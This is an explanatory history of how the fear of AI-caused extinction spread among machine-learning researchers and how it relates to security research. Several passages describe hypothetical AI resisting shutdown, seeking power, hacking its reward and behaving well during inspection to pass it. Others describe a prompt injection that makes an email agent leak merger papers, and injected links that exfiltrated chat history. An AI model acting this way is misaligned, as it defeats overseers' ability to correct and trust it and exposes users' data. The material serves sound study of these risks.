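# How fear of human extinction from AI spread among machine-learning researchers and the public, and how it relates to security research

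## What do "existential risk", "AI safety" and "AI security" mean?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently unable to control its own future. Until about 2015, most researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI that builds systems that learn from data, ignored or mocked this idea. By 2026, many of them took it seriously, as did some heads of leading AI companies and, in several polls, most Americans. Security research is a separate, older field that studies how existing systems fail when someone attacks them. Work on existential risk and security research now often overlap, but people in the two areas use "safety" and "security" to mean different things.

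The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk* (2013), which describes an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or a drastic and permanent loss of what that life could have become. The word "premature" is needed because, as Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe runs down, so extinction itself cannot be the catastrophe. The second half of the definition includes futures in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. Most of the argument about AI concerns this loss of control, with extinction as one possible result.

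### The argument in four steps

The belief that this risk is large enough to act on, the extinction worry for short, has several versions. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, sets out one of them in six premises, which condense to four steps:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability.
2. Their goals may not be ours.
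3. Most goals give a system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. So people could lose control for good.

(The two premises left over are that there will be strong incentives to build such systems, and that losing control to them really would be a catastrophe.)

The first step of Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at work that confers power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems must also make and carry out plans that take account of what power over people would bring. The human brain is not an obvious limit on what machines can do, since neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second and have to fit inside a skull, while a computer chip runs at around two billion cycles a second and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. An older version of the argument adds a feedback loop, in which a machine better than people at all intellectual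 work would also be better at designing machines, so its successors would soon far exceed human intelligence. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. Carlsmith's version does not depend on the loop, so doubts about the loop do not weaken it.

The usual source for the second step is Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which sets out the "orthogonality thesis" that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction and planning, and a system could be very good at both while aiming only to calculate more digits of pi. The thesis covers only what is possible, so any reason to expect bad goals has to come from how developers make these systems. They run a training process that adjusts the model until it scores well, rather than writing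 its goals in line by line, and a model can score well without doing what anyone wanted. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for how high the red brick reached. It learned to stand the red brick on end and let go. In another, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, an agent learned to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Alignment is the problem of getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend, and a system that pursues something else is misaligned. A "goal" here is whatever the system's behaviour steers towards, and having one doesn't require the system to be conscious or feel anything.

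The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Some things help with nearly any goal, so agents with very different goals would pursue them. For example, a machine built to calculate pi has reason to acquire more computers, which would let it calculate more digits, and to avoid being switched off, which would stop it. Modest goals are not obviously safer, because a system told to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to recheck that it had made 32. A shutdown button does not guarantee safety either. Burden et al. summarise a result by Nate Soares and colleagues that a system has reason to resist shutdown if its goals give shutdown too low a value, to provoke its overseers into pressing the button if the value is too high, and to take large risks if the designers balance the two exactly.

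Philosophers have strongly challenged this step. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that the argument tends to conflate: that power would help with most goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the third implies a catastrophe, and it does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other things matter too. Thorstad also reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give every living human tumours in order to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because it shows what a model writes about itself, not what it does when a task rewards harm. The logical objection is much stronger,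 but as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) observes of an earlier paper by Thorstad, it undercuts arguments for power-seeking without making a full case that agents would not seek power. Whether an agent would go as far as disempowering humanity therefore depends on what else it values. An agent with a single goal and no scruples would behave as Bostrom fears, while one with ordinary scruples would behave more like Thorstad at the bank, and it is an empirical question which kind training produces.

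Whether this leads to a permanent loss of control depends on circumstances as well as on the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with contributions from more than 100 experts, uses the term "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It lists three conditions: the system has the necessary abilities, it tends to use them against human control, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses a simpler test, which is whether people can still reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

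Direct evidence on these conditions is patchy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability of a system to copy itself to new machines. Six of the eight were rated "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The two available studies of self-copying had conflicting results, and the evidence on situational awareness (roughly, whether a model can tell what it is and when someone is testing it) leaned against it. The most common weakness was artificial test settings. Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on existential risk, so the modest grade is unlikely to be due to hostility to the idea. But the systems studied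 date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grade is of little use for judging the stronger ones that followed.

Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route at about 5% by 2070, raised it to more than 10% in May 2022, and described the estimate as highly unstable. People in the field call such a number a p(doom). It can't be interpreted without a date and a definition of doom.

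### Loss of control and misuse

In a misuse case, the system does what a malicious user asks, as when a chatbot helps a would-be poisoner make a chemical weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which the Korean internet company NAVER sorts public fears about AI into these two categories, loss of control and misuse. Making a system follow its user's intentions more faithfully would reduce the danger of loss of control but could increase the danger of misuse, so developers also train models to refuse some requests.

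Some cases fit neither category. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems that nobody could then recall. Humans could also lose control gradually, without malicious intent by any person or AI, as institutions hand over one decision after another until oversight is no longer practical. The four-step argument does not cover this gradual loss of control, and Uuk and colleagues left it out of their review.

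### How a security researcher thinks

Security research starts from the habit of asking how someone could make a thing fail, whereas engineers ask how it can work. *The Security Mindset* (2008), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, gives the example of SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier's first thought was to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police.

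Security analysis has three elements, according to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025): an asset worth protecting, an adversary who intends harm, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit. In AI, the asset might be private training data, the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), or the model's correct behaviour. Attackers can disrupt that behaviour with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the model gets them wrong. A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can know and do. Without one, the question "is it secure?" has no answer, because a defence that stops one attacker may not stop another. For example, a locked drawer protects a diary from a younger brother but not from a burglar with a crowbar.

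Security researchers also count failures differently. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, give the example of a fault that accident would trigger one time in a million. An attacker who controls the route to that fault can trigger it every time. In mathematical terms, work against accidents usually tries to make the average loss small, and work against attackers tries to make the largest loss small:

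$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(\theta, x)] \qquad \text{against} \qquad \min_\theta \; \max_{x \in A} \, L(\theta, x)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L for the harm or error on an input x, D for the inputs that occur in ordinary use, and A for all the inputs an attacker could supply. The two aims can conflict, because training a model to withstand adversarial examples often makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. They also lead people to judge the same defence differently. A security researcher considers a defence discredited if a single attack works against it, even if it prevents most accidents.

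### Safety and security

The usual distinction is that safety concerns harm without an attacker and security concerns harm from one. Qi and colleagues distinguish the two mainly by what needs protecting, with safety protecting the world from the system and security protecting the system from malicious outsiders. Lin and colleagues distinguish them by intent, so that safety means avoiding unintended harm and security means withstanding deliberate attack. Their analogy is a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the receiver detect that noise has garbled it. But an attacker can change the message and recompute the checksum, so the sender needs cryptography and a secret key to guard against tampering.

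The two definitions mostly agree, but they classify misuse differently. Suppose a user gets bomb-making instructions from a chatbot by using a jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. Qi and colleagues would treat preventing this as a safety aim because the harm would fall on the outside world, while Lin and colleagues would treat it as security because the user acted deliberately. Critics of jailbreak research argue that the bomb recipes are too naive to hurt anyone. Qi and colleagues answer that the guardrail is itself an asset, and that its failure matters even if today's recipes are harmless, because later models will be able to provide more dangerous information.

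Outside these papers, people use the terms even more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers malicious use, while a safety programme of the US National Science Foundation explicitly excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both safety and security. Among people worried about existential risk, "AI safety" long meant keeping a future superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) from harming humanity, and some still use it only for that. Practitioners also disagree about what "AI security" means.

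### One leak, seen twice

Suppose a company gives an AI agent (a language model that can act through software tools) access to its staff's email and files, and the agent forwards confidential merger papers to an outside address.

In the first version, a stranger emailed the company an instruction to find the merger papers and send them on. The model receives its owner's instructions and the stranger's email as the same kind of text, and it followed the email. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The asset is the papers, the attacker is anyone who can send an email, and the vulnerability is that the agent does not reliably distinguish instructions from text it is only meant to read. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which injected text made Amazon's business assistant, Q, produce links that sent the user's chat history to an attacker once the user clicked. A filter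 that stops 99 in 100 such messages gives little protection here, because the stranger can send a few hundred.

In the second version, the agent misjudged its task without any stranger involved. A manager asked it to send the lawyers everything on the merger, and it picked the other side's law firm out of the email thread. The questions here are how often this happens in ordinary use, how bad the results are, and whether training rewarded finishing the job over stopping to check. A measure that catches 99 in 100 such mistakes is a large improvement, because no attacker is looking for the one it misses.

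The company's record of sent mail would look the same in both versions. Some remedies would differ, but requiring a person's approval before the agent can send confidential files outside the company would serve for both. The causes also overlap. Lin and colleagues note that an overly trusting system has a safety flaw, which a prompt injection exploits. Qi and colleagues point out that unsecured safety measures do not hold up against people determined to defeat them.

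The four-step argument makes AI safety and AI security even harder to separate, because the adversary in it may be the AI system itself. A misaligned system that understands its situation well enough might behave well during an inspection in order to pass it, which bridges and aircraft never do. Carlsmith suggests that computer security may be the closest existing analogue to this problem.

### The people involved

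Four groups recur in this history. Machine-learning researchers build and study the systems, and most of them work on neither safety nor security. Researchers worried about existential risk at first came largely from philosophy, online communities and a few small institutes. They now also work in universities, government bodies and the frontier laboratories, which are the companies that train the most capable models. AI ethics researchers study harms that present systems already do to particular people, such as bias, unfair decisions and loss of privacy. Security researchers draw on computer security and cryptography to examine systems as an attacker would. One person can belong to several of these groups. Nicholas Carlini, well known for breaking other researchers' defences against adversarial examples, co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Dan Hendrycks, who has also written an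 overview of catastrophic AI risks.

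## Why did most machine-learning researchers dismiss the worry before 2020?

Some of the founders of AI warned about losing control of it. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first machine to surpass people at all intellectual work would be the last invention they ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Dafoe and Russell write in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Alan Turing, Marvin Minsky and Norbert Wiener also pointed to the danger. They credit Wiener with warning clearly in 1960 that a machine more intelligent than the people who set its objectives may do things they neither foresee nor can undo. According to Burden et al., nearly all thinking on the subject was speculative until about 2000.

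### From Asilomar to Puerto Rico

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, paid almost no attention to such worries until 2008–09, when its president, the Microsoft scientist Eric Horvitz, organised a panel on them. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), most of the researchers who met at Asilomar in California doubted that machines would ever improve themselves explosively. Bart Selman, who helped to run the panel, recalled the mood as "it's all academic". David McAllester, who led the group on long-term questions, was less sure, and thought it would be hubris to claim to be 99% certain of safety for fifty years. The panel called for more research, but some members feared that the meeting itself would cause unfounded alarm.

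Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, became a more authoritative advocate for the worry when he raised it on a conference panel in 2013. In April 2014 he published an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark, among others, arguing that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it and the long-term impact on whether anyone can. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out a few months later. It opens with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl's egg so they can raise an owl to protect them, and put off learning to tame owls until they have found one. The book sold well for a dense work of philosophy, and by January 2015 Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had all warned publicly about AI. *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (Popular Science, 2015) described Gates as joining "the A.I. panic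 of 2015".

That same month Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, hosted a closed meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, legal scholars and people worried about existential risk. Someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights, but the meeting was calmer than this advice implied. It led to an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", which more than 8,000 people signed. Musk pledged $10 million for grants, and researchers applied for them.

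*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out the agenda behind the letter. It begins with unemployment, the law on driverless cars, and autonomous weapons. It then lists four areas of technical research, and later returns to them for systems that might surpass people at most intellectual tasks.

| Area | Near-term problem | Long-term problem |
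|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving that a system meets its formal specification | Proving it for a system that modifies itself |
| Validity | Making sure that a system which meets its specification does no harm anyway | Giving powerful agents values that nobody can write down in full |
| Security | Keeping outsiders from manipulating a system | Containing a system that may attack from within |
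| Control | Letting people take over from a vehicle or weapon | Building systems that do not resist shutdown |

A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the validity problem. If its designers reward it for the amount of dirt it picks up, it can get more reward by emptying its container onto the floor and picking up the same dirt again.

Security was therefore on the agenda from the start. The near-term entry covers familiar topics such as software bugs, intrusion detection and malware, but does not mention adversarial examples. In the long-term entry, Russell and colleagues write that people may need to build "containers" for AI systems if nobody solves validity and control. They expect that defending against attacks from inside a system will give computer-security researchers interesting problems.

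The document discusses superintelligence only at the end. Russell and colleagues argue that the chance of building such systems need only be non-negligible to justify the long-term work, just as a non-negligible chance of fire leads people to insure their homes. A researcher could sign the letter without believing that extinction was likely, or even thinking about it. David Krueger, then a student in Yoshua Bengio's research group in Montreal, complained in an email to the group that the agenda lacked urgency, and guessed that this was deliberate, to win wider support. Russell and colleagues report that critics still called it "anti-AI".

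### The reasons researchers gave

The most common objection was that human-level AI was too far away. Andrew Ng, who had worked on AI at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, said in February 2015 that trying to stop AI from turning evil was like trying to combat overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem might matter in hundreds or thousands of years, but saw no productive way to work on it yet. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he cited machine translation as evidence. Translation systems had been trained on far more paired English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated far worse than people, so he concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms.

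Forecasts like this were too confident, and there were signs of it at the time. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that it would take at least twenty more years of basic research before machines could describe the content of an image. A month later Google announced a network that wrote image captions. Bengio told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that a machine would understand language when it could read a paragraph and give reasonable answers to any question about it, and that this was still far off. Language models now do this routinely. They still need much more text than a person does, as Ng's translation systems did, but they translate well anyway.

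Even if human-level AI was decades away, that would not have justified ignoring the problem, since solving it might also take decades. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) predicted human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but still argued for starting research on the problem because that research would take several decades. Ng's claim that nobody could yet work on the problem productively was harder to answer, because nobody knew what a dangerous system would look like or which experiments on existing systems would be informative.

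Researchers also remembered that every earlier wave of AI had brought irrational hype and then a backlash. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2016) attributed fellow AI researchers' reluctance to engage with the worry to the "AI winters", periods when the field lost funding and respect after early promises failed. Some researchers stopped using the term "AI" for their work. In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014), LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, compared researchers with a new technique to drivers who think they are on an open highway but are in thick fog, heading for a brick wall.

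This was a good reason to distrust anyone who promised human-level AI within a few years. But Bostrom had written that the book's argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close, and Russell did not expect one soon either. The field had also been too pessimistic at times. Conitzer pointed out that most researchers had dismissed the work that led to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, until it began to produce impressive results.

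Critics also questioned who was giving the warnings. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) objected that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers. When Bostrom spoke at the 2016 AAAI conference, Conitzer saw researchers complain on social media that the invitation gave a philosopher undeserved credibility. Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for AI, got a laugh by calling the talk blissfully devoid of data, though he admitted that the subject made this unavoidable.

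The complaint that the warnings came from outsiders was never quite accurate, since Russell and McAllester were insiders. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* collected the names of others, and Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, had made an ethics board a condition of its sale to Google. Krueger recalls, however, that people in deep learning dismissed Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning. Whether the people giving the warnings were insiders has no bearing on whether they were right. Tom Dietterich, then AAAI's president, raised a better objection when he asked what experiment could show whether an intelligence explosion would happen. No system was anywhere near the necessary ability, so researchers had little to experiment on.

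Etzioni also objected that the argument equated intelligence with autonomy. A program can be excellent at search or chess without choosing its own goals. This was a fair description of the systems of 2015, but developers would decide how much autonomy later systems had, and they stood to profit from software that could act without supervision.

Krueger suspects that deep learning's sudden success made its pioneers less willing to hear that this success might be dangerous. They had spent decades on an unpopular idea, and MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015) describes LeCun's first major advance, in 1995, as a "false dawn". Krueger's explanation is plausible, but it is a guess about motives and does not fit Geoffrey Hinton well.

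### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Journalists often asked Hinton, LeCun and Bengio about the risk because they are the three researchers most closely associated with the rise of deep learning. Records from the time show that the three held rather different positions, although Krueger writes that they all played down the risk.

At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, The New Yorker's reporter heard Hinton tell Bostrom that human-level AI would come "no sooner than 2070" and that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he continued the research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Asked whether people could control such a system, Hinton said that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Hinton later changed his position publicly, as Bengio did, but in 2015 he already accepted much of the argument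 about loss of control and differed mainly on when human-level AI would arrive.

Bengio told Knight that some people were "grossly overestimating" progress and that machines were "still so stupid" and improved themselves only very slowly and in narrow ways. Bengio agreed that people should discuss the long-term consequences, but worried more about near-term misuse, such as military uses and manipulative advertising. LeCun expected machines to rival human intelligence eventually but rejected the idea of a runaway "singularity", because growth that looks exponential at first often levels off. In City A.M.'s *Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*, LeCun said that an existential threat was possible but that people would have to be "very stupid" to let it happen. *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) reported that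 in April 2017 LeCun still thought human-level AI was decades away.

Krueger's 2026 memoir is valuable because Krueger entered the field in 2013 partly out of fear of extinction and argued with Bengio's group from the inside. Krueger writes that almost everyone openly mocked the concern at first. Krueger remembers Bengio blaming it on too much science fiction and arguing that whales have bigger brains than people without being superintelligent. One email thread on the subject ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

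Documents from the period support some of the memoir's account. Popular Science's article is mocking, and Conitzer reports hostility to Bostrom. But Conitzer also assumed that most AI researchers had shrugged and gone back to work. Krueger was more hopeful at the time than the memoir suggests. In a comment from about 2016 on V_V's *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (2016), Krueger wrote that Bengio, LeCun and Ng had all shifted their views on the issue and that attitudes in machine learning had made "tremendous progress". Yet the memoir describes Ng telling people that they are wasting their time. Its first part also wrongly placed Russell's warnings after Bostrom's book, which the second part corrected. The memoir is probably reliable on how colleagues treated Krueger, but less so on what they believed.

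### Etzioni's poll

In 2016 Etzioni tried to settle what experts thought by asking them. AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, an honour for people with long records of significant work in AI, and 80 replied (41%). There was only one question. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers:

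| Expected arrival | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0% |
| Between 10 and 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| Later than that | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and published the results under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell pointed out in their reply that the survey had not asked about threats. Russell had taken part himself and answered "more than 25 years". People can worry about a danger they expect to be far off, as they do with climate change. The same figures could have supported the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Etzioni had also complained that pessimists overlook the benefits of AI. Dafoe and Russell answered that people can study a technology's risks without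 overlooking its benefits, just as an engineer can study reactor meltdowns without overlooking the benefit of cheap electricity.

They were right about what the poll measured, but their own evidence was not much better. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That figure combines ordinary bad outcomes with existential catastrophe, so it cannot show how many feared extinction. AI Impacts put more detailed questions to machine-learning researchers in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Etzioni's poll does show that few of the fellows who replied expected superintelligence soon, and that only a quarter ruled it out.

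### Safety as an engineering problem

Dietterich had asked for experiments, and Ng had seen nothing useful to do. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had an answer to both. The six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Discussion of superintelligent agents, they argued, was unnecessary for this purpose and could become too speculative. Their main example was a robot that cleans offices:

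- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its cameras.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to learn which objects people want to keep, though it can't ask about every one.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it applies habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

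A graduate student could start on any of these problems. For example, Amodei and colleagues suggested studying distributional shift by building a speech recogniser that could detect when an unfamiliar accent was likely to cause errors.

Much of the older argument survived in these examples. The robot that blinds itself efficiently pursues a badly chosen objective, which is what Bostrom feared from a superintelligence. The example of power-seeking is a robot carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, which designers might prefer it not to do even if its plan does not involve using the water there. One way to discourage this would be to penalise "empowerment", a measure of how much information an agent's choice of actions can carry about the future state of its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues point out that this measures the precision of control rather than the size of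 the effect, so a button that can cut the power to a million homes counts as a single bit. They also expected accidents to matter more as systems became more autonomous, which partly answers Etzioni's objection that intelligence does not imply autonomy.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set its work apart from that of the people who had first raised the worry. Under the heading "Futurist Community", it described the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studied the risks of very advanced AI, as more philosophical and little concerned with modern machine learning. It listed security only as a related topic, defined as what a malicious adversary can do to a machine-learning system. The Puerto Rico agenda, by contrast, had made security one of four parts of robust AI. Because the paper framed safety as a matter of accidents, "AI safety" entered machine learning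 as a subject that did not cover deliberate attacks.

Conferences held workshops on the subject at about the same time. Tegmark presented a paper at an AAAI workshop on AI and ethics in 2015, and Conitzer sat on a panel about keeping AI beneficial at a workshop during the 2016 conference. Krueger recalls that the first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine-learning conference also took place in 2016, and says that the workshop and *Concrete Problems* gave the subject some legitimacy.

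Krueger sees the phrase "AI safety" as part of this effort, because it could cover both extinction and driverless car crashes. The broader meaning had a drawback for people concerned about extinction. In 2015 Bostrom told The New Yorker that practical problems might "swallow up the concerns for the longer term", though he granted that it could be useful to build ties with other researchers. Some of the worried researchers later adopted the term "AI existential safety" to restore the narrower meaning.

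In the years after 2016, Krueger found other researchers polite but uninterested. When strangers at conferences asked about Krueger's work, Krueger told them it was about stopping AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would reply that this was cool and that they worked on computer vision.

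## What changed researchers' minds after 2020?

The polite indifference that Krueger met at conferences faded after 2020, as language models improved much faster than most researchers had expected and companies needed alignment methods to turn them into products. In 2023, two of the three pioneers of deep learning said they had been wrong about the danger, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement about extinction. Not everyone involved had changed their mind. Many researchers took up alignment while still rejecting the extinction worry, and some signers had been worried for years but had kept quiet.

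### Faster progress

In 2015 the most common objection to the fear of extinction from AI was that human-level AI was far away, so anything that made it look closer would weaken the objection. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), a language model trained to predict the next piece of a text, could already translate and summarise, but getting it to do so took skill. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, let anyone with an internet connection use a later model by typing into a chat window, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. People could now see for themselves a machine come close to passing the test of language understanding that Bengio had set in 2016.

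People also began to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do whatever people can) sooner. In *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a set of interviews from late 2025, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner said that people had long expected AGI to take many decades, but that most predictions now ranged from the next few years to 20 years away.

The change began before ChatGPT made AI famous. Krueger, by then a professor, noticed from 2021, and more strongly in 2022, that established AI researchers were expressing serious concern about extinction and asking what they should do. Krueger had hoped for this for a decade and may have overestimated it. But Hinton also began to worry in this period, because of the progress that companies made in 2022, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*.

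If more capable models spread the worry, a disappointing one should reduce it, and the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 partly tested this. The model fell short of the expectations OpenAI had raised, and David Sacks, the Trump administration's "AI czar", declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Most of the people interviewed for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* had lengthened their timelines slightly but were as committed as before. Russell said that the case "isn't about imminence", which is consistent with what he and Bostrom had argued a decade earlier. But imminence had persuaded many of their colleagues, and interviews with prominent safety advocates cannot show whether those newer converts became less worried.

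### Alignment becomes useful

A model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. Customers pay for models that follow instructions, and developers trained models to do this with reward modelling, which safety researchers had worked on before there was a product to apply it to. People compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly.

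Krueger recalls that this practical value made alignment a normal research topic after curiosity and fear had both failed to make it one. For a while, students wanted to work on alignment and their professors told them it was a waste of time. Krueger had that conversation half a dozen times at every AI conference. Within a few years the field accepted alignment as a core technical problem, usually with the caveat that it was not an existential risk. Krueger's admission that arguments about extinction had little to do with this change is credible, because Krueger had good reason to credit them for it.

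The effect on the extinction worry was indirect. People who tuned language models saw every day that a trained system may not do what its developers want, which is the second step of the four-step argument. But they also saw engineers make progress on the problem, so the experience could reassure them as easily as alarm them. Krueger was alarmed, because reward modelling teaches a system to produce answers that people approve of, which gives little assurance about what it will do when nobody can judge the answer. Alignment could therefore make a model very useful long before it made the model safe. It also became hard to tell safety research from research that simply made models more capable.

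### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton already accepted much of the argument about loss of control in 2015, but until 2023 he believed the danger was far off. He told The Spectator that PaLM, a Google language model, had shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny. The interview, *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, dates from the day news broke that he was leaving Google. For 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed that brains were better than the programs that imitated them. He now thought that digital intelligence might be the better kind.

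Hinton's main reason for changing his mind was that computers can share what they learn. Many copies of one model can run on different machines and learn different things, and "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it", as Brown quotes him in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. A person who has learned quantum mechanics, by contrast, has to explain it slowly to someone else. Hinton had expected machines smarter than people to be "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but he now thought they might arrive in twenty years or only five.

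He also restated the argument about power-seeking using the example of a baby in a high chair. The baby drops a spoon, its mother picks it up, and the baby drops it again, because control over its mother makes its other goals easier to reach. Hinton expected that an AI system able to set its own sub-goals would soon discover that control helped it reach its other goals too.

When The Spectator's interviewer pressed Hinton for the chance that AI would wipe out billions of people, he reluctantly said 50%, reasoning that one should give that figure for two alternatives one barely understands. Carlsmith, by contrast, reached his estimate by multiplying the probabilities of separate premises. Hinton's figure is better read as an admission of ignorance than as a forecast, because it has no date attached and the same reasoning would give one in three if he had counted three outcomes, such as extinction,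 survival without control, and survival with it.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio says he read a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and followed its argument about misaligned systems. But he still thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and probably so different from current methods that nobody could design safeguards for it yet. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed anyway. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although its makers had probably just used more computing power and more or better data, without changing anything fundamental. This was evidence against Bengio's own papers, which had argued that deliberate reasoning needed ingredients that existing systems lacked. He had also spent more than two years on a method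 that might supply them. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

Bengio then read more of the safety literature and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He told TIME that it was "very challenging psychologically" to realise that work he had thought would be good for humanity might be catastrophic. He believes that researchers dismiss such thoughts because they need to see their work as good, and admits that he once did this himself. Krueger had guessed that deep learning's pioneers had a similar motive, and the explanation is more convincing coming from one of them. In his acknowledgements, Bengio thanks Krueger, who had argued with his research group about the subject years earlier.

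Hinton and Bengio added their standing in deep learning to the case, but no evidence that other experts lacked. Critics could not dismiss them as outsiders to the field, as they had dismissed Musk, Hawking and Russell. It is hard to say how many colleagues they persuaded, because GPT-4 appeared at almost the same time and may have persuaded the same people.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, whose president had hosted the Puerto Rico meeting, dated its open letter 22 March 2023, about a week after GPT-4's release. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits, according to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first saw the letter when they were asked to sign it.

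The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mainly demanded that all laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they did not pause quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. Under its proposal, laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material, legal liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

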